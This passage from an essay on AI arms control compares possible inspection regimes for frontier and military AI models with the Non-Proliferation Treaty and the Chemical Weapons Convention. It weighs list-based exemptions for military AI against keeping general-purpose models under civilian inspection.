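The exemption is much wider for the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. They choose which facilities to offer for inspection, and the United States excludes those with direct national security significance. This problem would be central to an AI agreement because, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. If both insisted on the privileges of nuclear powers, inspectors would mostly be checking the countries that hold the remaining 10 percent or so.

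Nuclear inspectors can also measure physical material. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed to make a bomb, and it can investigate if that much goes missing. But a developer can copy a model's weights without anything going missing. Belfield replies that training a frontier model still requires huge amounts of equipment and energy, and that the supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips involve one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is a good argument for inspecting training, but it does not help inspectors find out which army has a copy of the trained model.

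The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to solving the classification problem. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It allows chlorine for water treatment, for example, but not for use in a bomb. Permitted purposes include industry and medicine, as well as military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

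The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors visit. Sarin is on Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, is on Schedule 3. Chlorine is not on any schedule, but using it as a weapon still violates the convention.

An out-of-date list does less harm because the ban does not depend on the lists. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, Novichoks were not on the schedules, but the ban already covered their use as weapons. Members added that family of chemicals to Schedule 1 with effect from June 2020.

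An AI agreement could copy this structure. It would prohibit certain purposes for everyone, such as developing biological weapons, and use a list based on training compute and tested capabilities to decide which models need inspection. Officials could update the list as models improved. They would not have to decide whether a model was civilian, because the same criteria would apply to a defense ministry's model and a company's.

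The comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention has two weak points. Quantity is useful evidence for chemicals, because a small paint factory has no need for tonnes of a nerve agent ingredient, but one copy of a model is enough for almost any purpose. More importantly, members of the convention gave up an entire class of weapons, so they could accept inspections of their armed forces. No comparable consensus exists against military AI. Governments might agree to prohibit a few uses that they all fear, but they would resist inspections of the models their armies use for everything else.

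### The case for and against sorting by list

The best list would name the few kinds of military AI that are exempt and leave everything else under civilian inspection. It might include software that controls a particular weapon, or a model that runs only on a declared military network. Governments could negotiate the entries before anyone had a particular model to protect, and developers could apply them without asking for a ruling. Disputes would be about whether a system fits the wording, which is easier to settle than whether a government is honest about its intentions. Even rivals can agree on such entries, as they have in the Wassenaar Arrangement, although any one of them can block a new one.

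A short list would work well for the targeting model once someone installed it in a gun. It could also cover the army's copy of the drone-swarm software without exempting the rescuers' copy. The defense ministry's version would be harder to classify, but inspectors could at least check whether it ran on a separate network.

A list cannot sort the general-purpose frontier model, which is probably the most important of the four. Any entry broad enough to describe its military uses would also describe its civilian ones, as happened with intrusion software. If the entry were based on who uses the model, the model's classification would change with every new customer. Tighter wording would not fix this, because the model has no feature that makes it military or civilian.

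The parties to an agreement would have to adopt a rule that keeps every general-purpose model under civilian inspection, even when armed forces use it. The rule would be simple to apply and hard to evade, but it would let foreign inspectors examine models on which a country's own defense depends. The United States and China would have to accept this first.
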